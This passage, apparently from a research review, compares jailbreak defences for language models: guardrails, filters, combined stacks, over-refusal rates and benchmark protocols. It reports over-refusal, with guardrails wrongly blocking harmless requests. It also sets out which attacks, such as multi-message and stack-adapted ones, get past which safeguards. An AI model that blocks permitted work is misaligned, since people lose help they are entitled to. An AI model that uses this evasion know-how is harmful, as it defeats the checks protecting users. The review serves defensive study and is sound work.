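| Multijail | 95% | 72% | 49% | 51% | 78% |
| ActorBreaker | 62% | 52% | 46% | 2% | 24% |
| Average, Llama-3-8B | 91% | 58% | 92% | 39% | 77% |
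| Average, Mistral-7B | 31% | 69% | 88% | 45% | 71% |

Llama Guard blocked every otherwise successful attack by LLM-Adaptive and Best-of-N, but none by PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo. A likely reason is that the first two leave the request fairly visible. LLM-Adaptive optimises text around it, and Best-of-N makes small random changes to its wording. In PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, another language model writes a fluent new prompt that may hide the request's purpose. The share of attacks that Llama Guard appears to block could therefore range from none to all, depending on which of these methods a study tests.

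The percentages are based on different numbers of cases. On the undefended Llama model, Best-of-N had an attack success rate of 11%, or 22 successes, while PAIR had 37%, or 74. On Mistral-7B, Llama Guard stopped 25% of the PAIR prompts and 31% of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, so the zeros on Llama don't hold for every model.

Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads a model's internal states, did best on average for both models. It was weaker against Multijail, which translates requests into other languages, and ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several messages.

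SelfReminder consists only of a safety reminder in the system prompt. It was almost as good as Hidden State Guard on Llama-3-8B, but ranked last of the five defences on Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reminder depends on the model's own safety training, which is weaker in Mistral. The other four defences rank in the same order on both models, so testing only one model would have misled readers mainly about SelfReminder.

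None of the 130 percentages in the full results is negative, although Hong and colleagues found that defences can raise the ASR. This would happen if the researchers tested the defences only on prompts that had already succeeded, because such a test measures the harmful answers a defence removes but misses any it adds. SmoothLLM would look much better on this measure than it did in the other study.

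### Measuring over-refusal and other damage

Researchers have several ways to count harmless requests that go wrong, and each one detects a different kind of damage.

XSTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, along with contrasting prompts that a model should refuse. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would fit the first group. If a filter blocks it because of the word "kill", that counts as an over-refusal. OR-Bench applies the same idea on a much larger scale, with 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are harmless.

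Wang, Ji and colleagues measured each guardrail's false positive rate on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench and 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. The guardrail with the highest rate differed between the two sets. It was one version of SelfDefend, which has a second language model check prompts, on OR-Bench (22.1%), and GradientCuff, which uses gradients, on the ordinary instructions (8.3%).

A rate from OR-Bench is also very different from a rate on real traffic. Suppose a filter blocks 22% of harmless prompts that look toxic and no other harmless prompts. If one harmless request in 200 looks toxic, the filter blocks about 0.1% of harmless traffic. The 22% is not comparable with the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its deployed classifiers, because the two rates cover different populations of requests.

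A guardrail's false positive rate counts every harmless prompt it blocks, including those that the model would have refused anyway. Hong and colleagues instead measure how much the share of refusals rises when they add the defence. Their harmless prompts are exam questions and writing tasks, which don't resemble harmful requests. Their test can therefore detect a defence that blocks nearly everything, but it could miss one that mistakenly refuses only harmless questions about drugs or weapons.

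Counting refusals also misses bad answers. Back-translation raised the refusal rate on the hosted models' written answers by 2.6 points but lowered their FollowBench score by 51.9. JailGuard raised refusals by 26.4 points, but its losses on FollowBench and IFEval were much smaller than back-translation's.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss damage to instruction following. On the five open models, SmoothLLM appeared to improve accuracy by 1.4 points, about 7 answers out of 500, but it lowered the FollowBench score by 13.0 points and the IFEval score by 13.9. RPO lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 1.8 points and the IFEval score by 7.2.

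The format of the questions probably explains much of this. A model can often choose the right answer to a slightly garbled multiple-choice question, and it will sometimes be right by luck. A request for three paragraphs that avoid a certain word gives it more ways to fail, since one damaged instruction is enough to spoil the result. The open-ended tests are more relevant to a shop's customer-service chatbot, which mostly writes answers.

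Xu and colleagues tested usefulness mainly with mathematics and logic problems. SelfReminder, Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard caused little or no loss, and Circuit Breakers caused a small one. Aligner did worse because it rewrites answers and sometimes made correct ones wrong. These results are good evidence of how the defences affect mathematics and logic, but weak evidence about over-refusal, because such problems contain nothing that a safety filter would flag.

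### Delay and memory

A defence also costs time and computing resources. These are the average additions that Xu and colleagues measured:

| Defence | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 0 | 0 | 0.2 seconds |
| SelfReminder | 87 | 0 | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama Guard | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 seconds |
| Hidden State Guard | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 seconds |
| Aligner | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 seconds |

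Circuit Breakers adds almost no time at this stage because the developers do the work in training, which the table leaves out. The best defence in the study, Hidden State Guard, adds about three seconds. Aligner adds half a minute and protects less than the other four on Llama-3-8B, so this version of it seems a poor choice for a chatbot.

In the tests by Wang, Ji and colleagues, most guardrails added no more than about half a second of delay. The main exception was GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step before it gives a verdict. It was slow and used the most memory. Some prompt checks reduced the total response time on attacks, because the target model did not have to write a response to a blocked prompt.

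Studies disagree about how much SmoothLLM slows a model down. Hong and colleagues report 104.4 seconds per run, the longest of the nine defences they tested, while Wang, Ji and colleagues found a moderate delay. One reason is that Hong and colleagues timed the whole run, while Wang, Ji and colleagues counted only the time the defence added. The software may also have handled SmoothLLM's copies of each prompt differently. Hong and colleagues used ten copies, and generating ten answers one after another takes far longer than generating them together on a powerful processor.

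The times in Hong and colleagues' study are also odd because the perplexity filter took only 1.2 seconds, though it has to generate five candidate answers, while the output filter took 9.1 seconds to search one answer for certain words. The perplexity filter ran only on local models and the output filter also ran on hosted ones, so the times probably reflect the models and servers as much as the defences.

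### Putting everything into one score

Wang, Ji and colleagues rank guardrails by their average score on five measures: attack success rate (ASR), delay, memory, false positive rate and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. On each measure, the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

Prompt Guard, a very small classifier from Meta, ranked first. It needed almost no time or memory and blocked few harmless prompts, but it let through about 60% of the attack prompts. GuardReasoner, when used to check prompts, had the lowest attack success rate but ranked last.

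This ranking depends heavily on giving each measure equal weight, which makes delay and memory together 40% of the score. If we average only the two security measures and the false positive rate, the version of GuardReasoner that checks answers rises from eleventh place to first, and Prompt Guard falls from first to seventh. The second ranking better suits a company with spare processors and dangerous subject matter. Wang, Ji and colleagues say that the best choice depends on the deployment.

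Scaling from best to worst also makes each score depend on which guardrails are included. If a very slow guardrail were added, the delay scores of the existing ones would move closer to 1, and differences in delay between them would matter less.

### Does a defence's class predict its performance?

If defences in the same class performed alike, a developer could choose a class first and a method later. Wang, Ji and colleagues used three guard models to check both prompts and answers, so their study allows a direct test of whether guardrails that act at the same stage perform alike. The results below are for Llama-3-8B, which had an average ASR of 23.7% without a guardrail. The false positive score runs from 0 for the worst guardrail in the study to 1 for the best.

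| Guard model | ASR, checking prompts | ASR, checking answers | False positive score, prompts | False positive score, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% | 0.56 | 0.91 |

The choice of guard affected security much more than whether it checked prompts or answers. Replacing Llama Guard with GuardReasoner changed the attack success rate by more than 8 points, while moving a guard from prompts to answers changed it by at most 1.5. All three guards made fewer false alarms on harmless requests when they checked answers. The guard's position also affected delay, because a guard that checks answers has to wait for the target model to write something.

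A guardrail's technique is a poor predictor of its memory use. GradientCuff and GradSafe both use gradients, and Wang, Ji and colleagues put them in the same technical class. But GradientCuff needed almost no extra memory, while GradSafe needed more than Llama Guard, which runs a second language model. Attacks also succeeded less often against GradientCuff, at an average rate of 14.8% compared with 22.4% for GradSafe.

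Hong and colleagues also compare classes of defence, and warn that removing a single method can change the ranking. In their results for hosted models, the output class (the output filter and JailGuard) has an average gain of 16.9 points, the input class (the input filter alone) has 16.8, and the prompt-transformation class (back-translation and SmoothLLM) has an average of 12.9. If we drop SmoothLLM, the prompt-transformation class rises to 22.0 and comes first. If we drop the output filter instead, the output class falls to 10.0 and comes last.

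When a study tests only one or two methods per class, the class average depends mostly on which methods the researchers happened to pick. The same is true of classes of attack. On the hosted models, attacks that disguise a prompt's wording did 2.3 points better than the others, but 1.7 points worse when one method, CodeChameleon, was excluded.

A developer can therefore use a defence's class to learn something about the resources and access it needs, such as whether it requires the model's weights or has to wait for the model's answer. These studies give little reason to expect the class to predict how many attacks the defence will stop.

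### Where the studies agree and where they clash

All four studies indicate that no tested defence is best in every respect. Two also found that attacks spread over several messages are especially hard to stop. In Xu and colleagues' study, even Hidden State Guard achieved reductions of only 32% and 46% against ActorBreaker. Wang, Ji and colleagues used X-Teaming, in which a group of language models plans and adjusts the conversation. Its ASR was 91% on the undefended Llama-3-8B and at least 85% with every guardrail except GradientCuff, which cut it to 64%. Hong and colleagues' ASRs would probably have been higher if they had tested multi-message attacks.

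GradSafe lowered the average attack success rate by 1.3 points in both studies that tested it, even though they used different models, attacks and judges. Some of this agreement is surely luck.

SmoothLLM lowered the ASR in Hong and colleagues' study, by 3.8 points on hosted models and 7.2 on open ones, but raised it from 23.7% to 30.3% in Wang, Ji and colleagues' study. The rise comes from one multi-message attack, ActorAttack, whose ASR increased from 22.7% to 89.3%. Across the other eight attacks, the average ASR was 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% with no defence. Without ActorAttack, both studies therefore show a small benefit, and their disagreement depends on whether the test includes conversations. SmoothLLM still worked well against GCG, the attack Robey and colleagues designed it to stop, cutting the ASR from 13% to 2%.

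Perplexity filters perform differently depending on how they are set up. Jain and colleagues' filter let through at most 1% of GCG prompts, while the one Wang, Ji and colleagues tested let through 62%. Both teams set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a list of plain harmful requests, but one used AdvBench and the other JailbreakBench. A single oddly worded request in the list can raise the threshold enough to make the filter lenient. The teams also used different GCG strings and different models to calculate perplexity, so the threshold may not be the only cause of the gap.

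Llama Guard is the most troublesome case, because two studies tested it on the same target, Llama-3-8B. It stopped 58% of successful attacks on average in Xu and colleagues' study but reduced the average ASR by only about 4% in Wang, Ji and colleagues'. The studies used different attacks, but the results differed widely even for similar ones. Llama Guard stopped 96% of successful GPTFuzzer (also called LLM-Fuzzer) attacks in the first study and 8% in the second.

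Two differences between the studies could explain most of this gap. Wang, Ji and colleagues let the attack search for new prompts against the defended system, with up to 200 queries to the target, whereas the first study seems to have reused prompts that had worked without a defence. The studies may also have used different versions of the guard. Wang, Ji and colleagues used the original, with 7 billion parameters, while Xu and colleagues imply that theirs was larger. Adapting the attack to the defence can't be the whole explanation, because the original guard also did almost nothing against ActorAttack, whose prompts were fixed in advance.

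Studies also disagree about how often Prompt Guard blocks harmless requests. Mia and colleagues found that it rejected all 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. In Wang, Ji and colleagues' study, it blocked few of the OR-Bench prompts, which are meant to be just as easy to block by mistake. It also let through all the Bengali attack prompts from MultiJail. A difference this large probably comes from the version of the classifier, its threshold, or which of its labels the researchers treated as a reason to block. A developer would need to know those settings to predict from either study how Prompt Guard will behave.

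## What changes when defences are combined?

Developers usually use more than one defence. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes a strategy called defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. Testing each defence separately cannot show how well they will work together, because they may fail on the same prompts or interfere with one another.

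### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a system has two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, and it blocks a prompt if either filter flags it. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the attacks the first let through, so 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter blocks no additional attacks and 10% still get through.

For filters with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of attacks that gets past both is

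$$P = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With two 10% filters and a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get through.

False positives also add up, because one filter's mistake is enough to block a harmless request. If each filter blocks 5% of harmless requests, the combined results are:

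| How the filters' errors overlap | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 10% |
| As much as chance predicts | 1% | 9.75% |
| Completely | 10% | 5% |

Overlap therefore lets more attacks through but blocks fewer harmless requests. A system could instead block a request only when both filters flag it. If the filters' errors were independent, this would block 0.25% of harmless requests but miss 19% of attacks.

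False positives are a practical problem in deployed systems. When a biology question triggers the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in testing, and said users should see far fewer of them on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

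### How much real filters overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, miss the same dangerous actions. Two language models used as checkers each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed more on its own, 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the models, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

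Filters can miss the same attacks without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are hard for any filter to spot. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard, and each filter independently misses half of those and none of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% of all attacks, but 5% get past both, about the same as for Yang's two models. Yang could not determine how much of the models' overlap came from difficulty, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on the method. The actions also came from fixed lists, whereas an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that no rule matched.

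Overlap also varies between attacks. Luo and Han tested Llama Guard and WildGuard as checks on Vicuna's answers, separately and together. The table shows the ASR when an attack tries each of its variants once. The "if independent" column is calculated from the separate results.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSN, which adds computed text | 79.3% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
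| ReNeLLM, in which a model rewrites the request | 59.8% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

Under the DSN attack, about five times as many requests succeeded against Llama Guard and WildGuard together as would be expected if the two failed independently. Under ReNeLLM, the number was close to what independent failures would produce. This is a rough test, because one variant of a request may get past Llama Guard and a different one past WildGuard.

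### Attacking the whole stack

Besides overlapping, some defences change what the others receive as input. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports tests of a seven-layer stack around Vicuna-7B, including a perplexity filter, a guard model, two probes, a safety reminder and a defence like SmoothLLM. Against the main attack, the guard model alone cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, and all seven layers together cut it to 2%. But a different attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard model.

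The researchers then removed the guard model to study the other six layers. When they attacked each layer separately, all six failed on 47% of the requests. When they attacked the six-layer stack as a whole, the attacks succeeded on 57%.

Some of that gap probably comes from chance, because the attack is a random search and may fail in one of six separate runs even if the layer did nothing. For example, two of the filters blocked none of the attack's final prompts, yet the separate tests predicted an attack success rate of 65% for the pair, and the measured rate was 72%.

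Chance is less likely to explain the results on harmless requests. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused in at least one test. The combined layers refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. The safety reminder, which changes the model's instructions, and the SmoothLLM-like defence, which changes the prompt, together caused refusals that neither had caused alone.

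### CASCADE: choosing a combination

Luo and Han's CASCADE study offers a procedure for choosing between combinations. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences at three of the six stages in their scheme: input guard, input modification and output guard. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Select the attacks.** Luo and Han sorted the attacks into five groups, ran them on six undefended models and kept five strong ones. Every attack in a group had the same query budget per request: 15 for text computed on other models, 5 for templates that dictate the answer's style, 5 for templates that give the model a persona, 36 for templates that disguise the request, and 80 for prompts written by another model. They dropped the persona group because it did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.
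2. **Select defences by utility.** Within each stage, they kept up to four single defences, and up to four combinations of each size, that best preserved the quality of three models' ordinary answers.
3. **Test those defences against the attacks.** They used Vicuna and GPT-3.5, whose high ASRs without a defence make differences between defences easier to see. The query budgets stayed the same.
4. **Combine defences from different stages.** They again selected by utility first, then measured the ASR.

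They recommend three combinations for different priorities. The ASRs below cover the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Without a defence, the average was 95.9%. Utility is the relative change in how often a judge model chose the defended model's answers over a reference model's.

| Priority | Defences | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Utility | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompt; a safety reminder; Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the answer | 2.5% | 7% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
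| Utility | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompt; Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the answer | 5.3% | 20% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Low memory | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt | 12.5% | 57% | −9.6% | None |

These combinations stop many attacks, but the averages don't show which attacks still often work. The low-memory combination stopped two of the five attacks completely, while ReNeLLM still succeeded for 57% of requests on GPT-3.5. Another combination gave stronger protection, with an average ASR below 2%, but reduced utility by 14.3%.

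Luo and Han then tested the recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, few of which had appeared in the earlier tests, and also counted how many of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts each system rejected. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Combination | Average ASR, GPT-5.4-mini | Average ASR, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless prompts rejected | Utility |
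|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28.1% | 76.5% | 0%, 0% | – |
| Security | 0% | 3.3% | 7.6%, 8.0% | +1.4%, −0.5% |
| Utility | 0.3% | 3.8% | 8.0%, 7.2% | −1.9%, −2.5% |
| Low memory | 4.4% | 14.2% | 1.2%, 1.2% | −6.3%, −10.1% |

The protection carried over well. However, the low-memory combination rejected the fewest harmless prompts but reduced the quality of ordinary answers most, so the two measures of usefulness rank the combinations differently.

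CASCADE covers only jailbreaks sent in a single message by a user with black-box access. It excludes prompt injection and attacks spread over several messages, which beat nearly every guardrail that Wang, Ji and colleagues tested. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, so they may have missed attacks that work well against a particular defence. They also narrowed down the defences for each stage separately, so they could have discarded two that are mediocre alone but good together.

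### When later training undoes earlier training

CASCADE leaves out defences that change the model's weights. These can interfere with one another more directly, since each round of training alters the same weights as the last. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied such defences one after another to six open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used "defence" broadly and chose two methods for each of three aims:

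- **Safety:** DPO, which trains the model to prefer safe answers, and CAT, a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's numerical representation of the input.
- **Privacy:** NPO and RMU, two unlearning methods. The researchers tested them on facts about fictitious authors that they had first trained the models to memorise.
- **Fairness:** Unbias and task-vector editing, which reduce a model's preference for stereotyped sentences.

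Pairing each method with every method for a different aim, in both orders, gave 24 sequences per model and 144 in total. Let $S_0$ be the risk the earlier defence targets before any training, $S_1$ the same risk after that defence, and $S_2$ the risk after the later one. The share of the earlier improvement that the later defence undoes is

$$\frac{S_2-S_1}{S_0-S_1}$$

In 57 of the 144 sequences, the later defence achieved its own aim but weakened the earlier protection. Some of these losses were tiny, but in 31 sequences the later defence undid more than a tenth of the earlier improvement. The clearest pattern was that CAT weakened fairness protection in all 12 sequences where it came second. Meng and colleagues trained each sequence only once, so another run might give different results for a particular pair.

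The order can matter too. These are the ASRs for Gemma-2-2B on a set of harmful prompts:

| Order | At the start | After one defence | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (safety), then NPO (privacy) | 56.9% | 40.5% | 51.9% |
| NPO (privacy), then DPO (safety) | 56.9% | 80.8% | 60.8% |

When DPO came first, NPO undid 70% of DPO's improvement, so Meng and colleagues count this order as a conflict. They do not count the reverse order as one, because DPO left NPO's privacy protection intact. But the reverse order ended with the higher ASR, because NPO had made the model much less safe before DPO began. Developers should therefore check every risk at the end of training, as well as what each step undid.

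Meng and colleagues suggest that a later defence can move a model's hidden states back towards where they were before the earlier defence. They examined 11 sequences of defences, looking for directions in the hidden states that affect each risk. They then reversed the earlier defence's shift along such a direction and measured whether the risk rose, to check that the defence relied on that shift. The later training moved the hidden states in the opposite direction to the earlier shift in all eight sequences where protection weakened, and in the same direction in the other three.

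That is good evidence for one possible cause, but the size of the push does not predict the damage. DPO followed by NPO on Gemma-2-2B had one of the weakest opposing pushes and the largest loss of the 11. In six of the conflicts already analysed, adding a penalty for opposing pushes to the later training removed the loss of earlier protection and kept at least 96.9% of the later defence's benefit. The penalty has not been shown to work on other conflicts.

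### What one more defence adds

A ranking of individual defences helps a developer choose one, but a developer who already has a filter needs to know which additional attacks a second defence would stop. Suppose the existing filter misses 10% of attacks. If a second filter also misses 10%, and half of those are attacks the first misses too, 5% of attacks get past both. If the second filter instead misses 30%, but its errors are independent of the first's, only 3% get past both, so it is the better addition despite being weaker on its own.

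Yang found that adding rules for cloud systems cut a rule set's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But none of the additional actions these rules caught had got past any group of three model checkers, so the new rules would have added no protection to a system that already used three such checkers.

In CASCADE, the value of a perplexity filter depended on which input guards were already there:

| Guards already in place | Average reduction in ASR without the filter | With the filter |
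|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | 69.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 70.1% | 76.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 94.2% | 95.4% |

The perplexity filter adds less to a strong set of guards partly because fewer attacks remain for it to stop. But it also complements some guards better than others. It cut the remaining attack success rate (ASR) by about a third when added to Prompt Guard 2, and by about a fifth when added to gpt-oss-safeguard. Prompt Guard 2 missed many DSN prompts, and the filter caught nearly all of those.

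A defence that seems useless alone can also help when combined with others. SeqBreak, which hides a request in a series of other tasks, succeeded for every request on an undefended Vicuna and for 96% when the only defence was a safety reminder. With the security combination's guards but no reminder, the ASR was 19%, and adding the reminder cut it to 5%. The reminder made each attempt less likely to work, but with 36 attempts and no other defence, at least one nearly always succeeded. Adding the reminder to the same guards raised ReNeLLM's ASR from 1% to 5%, so its value depended on the attack even within one stack.

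## What common evaluation protocols have been proposed, and what do they leave out?

Yang, Luo and Han, and Meng and colleagues each designed their own test of combined defences, so their results aren't directly comparable. A common protocol would set the main choices in advance, such as the harmful requests, the judge and the model's settings. Since 2024, academic researchers, an industry consortium and government bodies have proposed parts of such a protocol.

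### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, looked at ten papers on automated jailbreak attacks and found at least nine different ways of testing them. With judges that look for refusal phrases, changing only the number of tokens the model generated moved the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. Their protocol therefore fixes the requests, the judge and the number of generated tokens, which it sets at 512.

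HarmBench's judge is a trained classifier. Mazeika and colleagues first tested candidate judges on three kinds of difficult text: answers that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many judges from earlier papers did badly. HarmBench counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to carry out the request, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. This separates a model's willingness from its skill, but the attack success rate (ASR) therefore doesn't show how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

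JailbreakBench (Chao et al.), which appeared the same year, added harmless requests and a public store of attack prompts. Each record contains the prompt, the model's answer, the verdict, the attack's settings and usually the number of queries, so another team can replay the attack. Researchers who submit an attack must declare its access as black-box, white-box or "transfer" (prompts prepared on a different model).

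| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510, of which 110 include an image | 100 |
| Harmless requests | None | 100, on matching topics |
| Answer length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Judge | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task; a separate program for copyright | Llama-3-70B with written instructions |
| Attacks | 18 supplied | Any that researchers submit |
| Rule against overfitting | No tuning on the 410 test requests | No use of the judge in developing a submission |

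Results from HarmBench and JailbreakBench are not comparable because the two protocols set different answer lengths, which Mazeika and colleagues had found to affect results, and use different judges. On 300 examples labelled by experts, JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 78.3%.

Both protocols also leave gaps in how they evaluate defences. Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on safety measures inside the model, so their main comparison of 33 models provides little evidence about filters. Chao and colleagues supplied five defences that anyone can add to a model, including SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter, but tested them by replaying prompts developed against the undefended models. They call this possibly the simplest type of evaluation, and left it to others to adapt attacks to each defence.

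Researchers now mostly use parts of HarmBench and JailbreakBench instead of following either protocol in full. Hong and colleagues took requests from both, and Luo and Han used HarmBench's classifier to score answers to JailbreakBench's requests. A paper that "uses HarmBench" may have used only the requests, in which case its ASR is no more comparable with the original results than if the researchers had written new requests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as a standardised benchmark.

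### Three academic protocols

Hong and colleagues describe each result by five components, $\langle M, A, D, S, J\rangle$: the target model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge. Two results are directly comparable only when all five components and their relevant settings match. For example, "SmoothLLM on Qwen3-8B" is an incomplete description because it omits how many copies of the prompt the defence makes and how it changes them. Their software saves the prompts, answers, verdicts, settings, query counts, calls to helper models, running time and date of every test, so that readers can check whether two results are directly comparable.

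Testing every attack against every defence on every model takes a lot of computation. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on five open models, but only 16 attacks and five defences on six hosted models, because the others need access to a model's weights. Including tests with no attack or no defence, there were 1,662 combinations. Even with only 100 requests per combination, they had 166,200 answers to judge.

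The rule works well within a study but is hard to follow across studies, partly because companies keep changing the models they host. It also doesn't specify which settings are "relevant". An attack's helper model, for example, matters more than most people would have guessed. In comparing their work with earlier studies, Hong and colleagues credit nobody else with keeping the helper fixed, though Shen and colleagues used one helper model throughout.

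Xu and colleagues concentrate on what to measure. They reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and report that 20 evaluated attacks by ASR alone. Their own framework, Security Cube, has these measures:

| What is tested | Measures |
|---|---|
| Attack | ASR; stability; success on a second model; that success divided by success on the first model; concentration on a few models; depth of disruption; cost in tokens and time |
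| Defence | Relative reduction in ASR; change in performance on ordinary tasks; cost in tokens, time and memory |
| Judge | Difference between its ASR and the human ASR; agreement with other annotators; cost in tokens |

Depth of disruption is the distance between a model's average hidden state for successful attack prompts and its average hidden state for failed ones. It needs white-box access. The concentration measure, which they call CIPA, borrows a formula that economists use for market shares. If an attack has success rates $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$ on $N$ models, then

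$$\text{CIPA} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2$$

An attack that works on only one of four models scores 1, and one that works equally well on all four scores 0.25. The second attack would score 0.25 whether it succeeded 90% or 1% of the time, so the score means little without the attack success rate.

The stability measure is misleadingly named, because it shows how evenly an attack's successes are spread over requests, not how predictable the attack is. Researchers repeat an attack several times on each request, calculate a success rate for each request, and take the standard deviation of those rates. A low figure is supposed to mean a reliable attack. But an attack that always works on half the requests and never on the others has a standard deviation of 50 points, the highest possible, even though it gives the same result every time. If the attack instead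 had a 50% chance on every request, the standard deviation would be zero, although nobody could predict any single attempt. The measure is still useful because the spread affects what a persistent attacker can achieve.

Security Cube has seven measures for attacks and only three for defences. None of the three shows whether a defence that works on one model will also work on another, though Xu and colleagues' own results for the safety reminder SelfReminder differed greatly between two models. Over-refusal also has no separate measure, so it affects the score only if the ordinary tasks happen to include requests that a filter might block.

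Wang, Ji and colleagues designed their framework for guardrails, which they rank on five measures. Two measure security (the attack success rate and the share of attacks let through), two measure efficiency (delay and memory use), and one measures utility (the share of harmless requests blocked).

Counting blocked requests is enough for a guardrail that either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, but not for SmoothLLM, which can make an answer worse without blocking the request.

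A team could follow all three protocols at once, since Hong and colleagues specify what has to match and the other two groups specify what to measure. But none requires everyone to use the same models, requests and attacks. Xu and colleagues tested Llama Guard on Llama-3-8B with a careful framework, and so did Wang, Ji and colleagues, but the two groups got very different results.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

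MLCommons went further and fixed nearly every part of the test. Version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, from October 2026, has a documented procedure for each choice. Maple and colleagues describe how it works:

1. **Requests.** They started with about 12,000 public prompts and tried them on 12 models. They kept prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, and ranked these by how many models had answered safely. From the top 75 for each of eleven hazards, two people picked 24 that were short, clear and easy to rewrite, for a total of 264.
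2. **Systems.** They ranked openly available chat models by downloads over the past month and allowed one model per company in each of two size classes. This gave ten models, but two became unavailable on the hosting service before testing, which left eight.
3. **Attacks.** They chose twelve known single-message attacks to represent the eight categories in MLCommons's classification. They later excluded one attack, and with it one category, because the judge could not handle it properly.
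4. **Testing.** Each model received the plain requests and the rewritten versions under the same settings.
5. **Judging.** A group of language models scored every answer.

The judges give each answer two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" is how far the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" is how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe. An answer that condemns phishing but then provides a convincing phishing email scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it is unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

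The main result is the Resilience Gap. If NVR is the share of answers that the judges consider acceptable (the "non-violating rate"), then

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{NVR}_{\text{plain}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

This is the same as the unsafe rate under attack minus the unsafe rate for plain requests. For all eight models together, the rise from 11.08% to 18.65% gives a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The average hides a wide range between hazards:

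| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

The rates under attack are fairly similar across hazards, so most of the variation in the gap comes from the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that an attack has the most refusals to get around on the hazards that models refuse most reliably. The result for weapons is worrying because a developer who tested only plain requests would have thought the models fairly safe. But the plain rates come from small samples. Eight models were each given 24 requests per hazard, which makes 192 answers, so the 1.56% for violent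 crimes is three unsafe answers.

The choice of requests also affects the gap. Before the benchmark began, every request had produced unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models. If the researchers had picked requests that every model refused, the plain rate would have been lower and the gap probably larger. Maple and colleagues note that their requests are not a random sample of each hazard.

#### What a negative gap means

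Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps. This could be due to the models themselves, such as their robustness or confusion, but Maple and colleagues suggest that the judges may also have failed to understand disguised answers.

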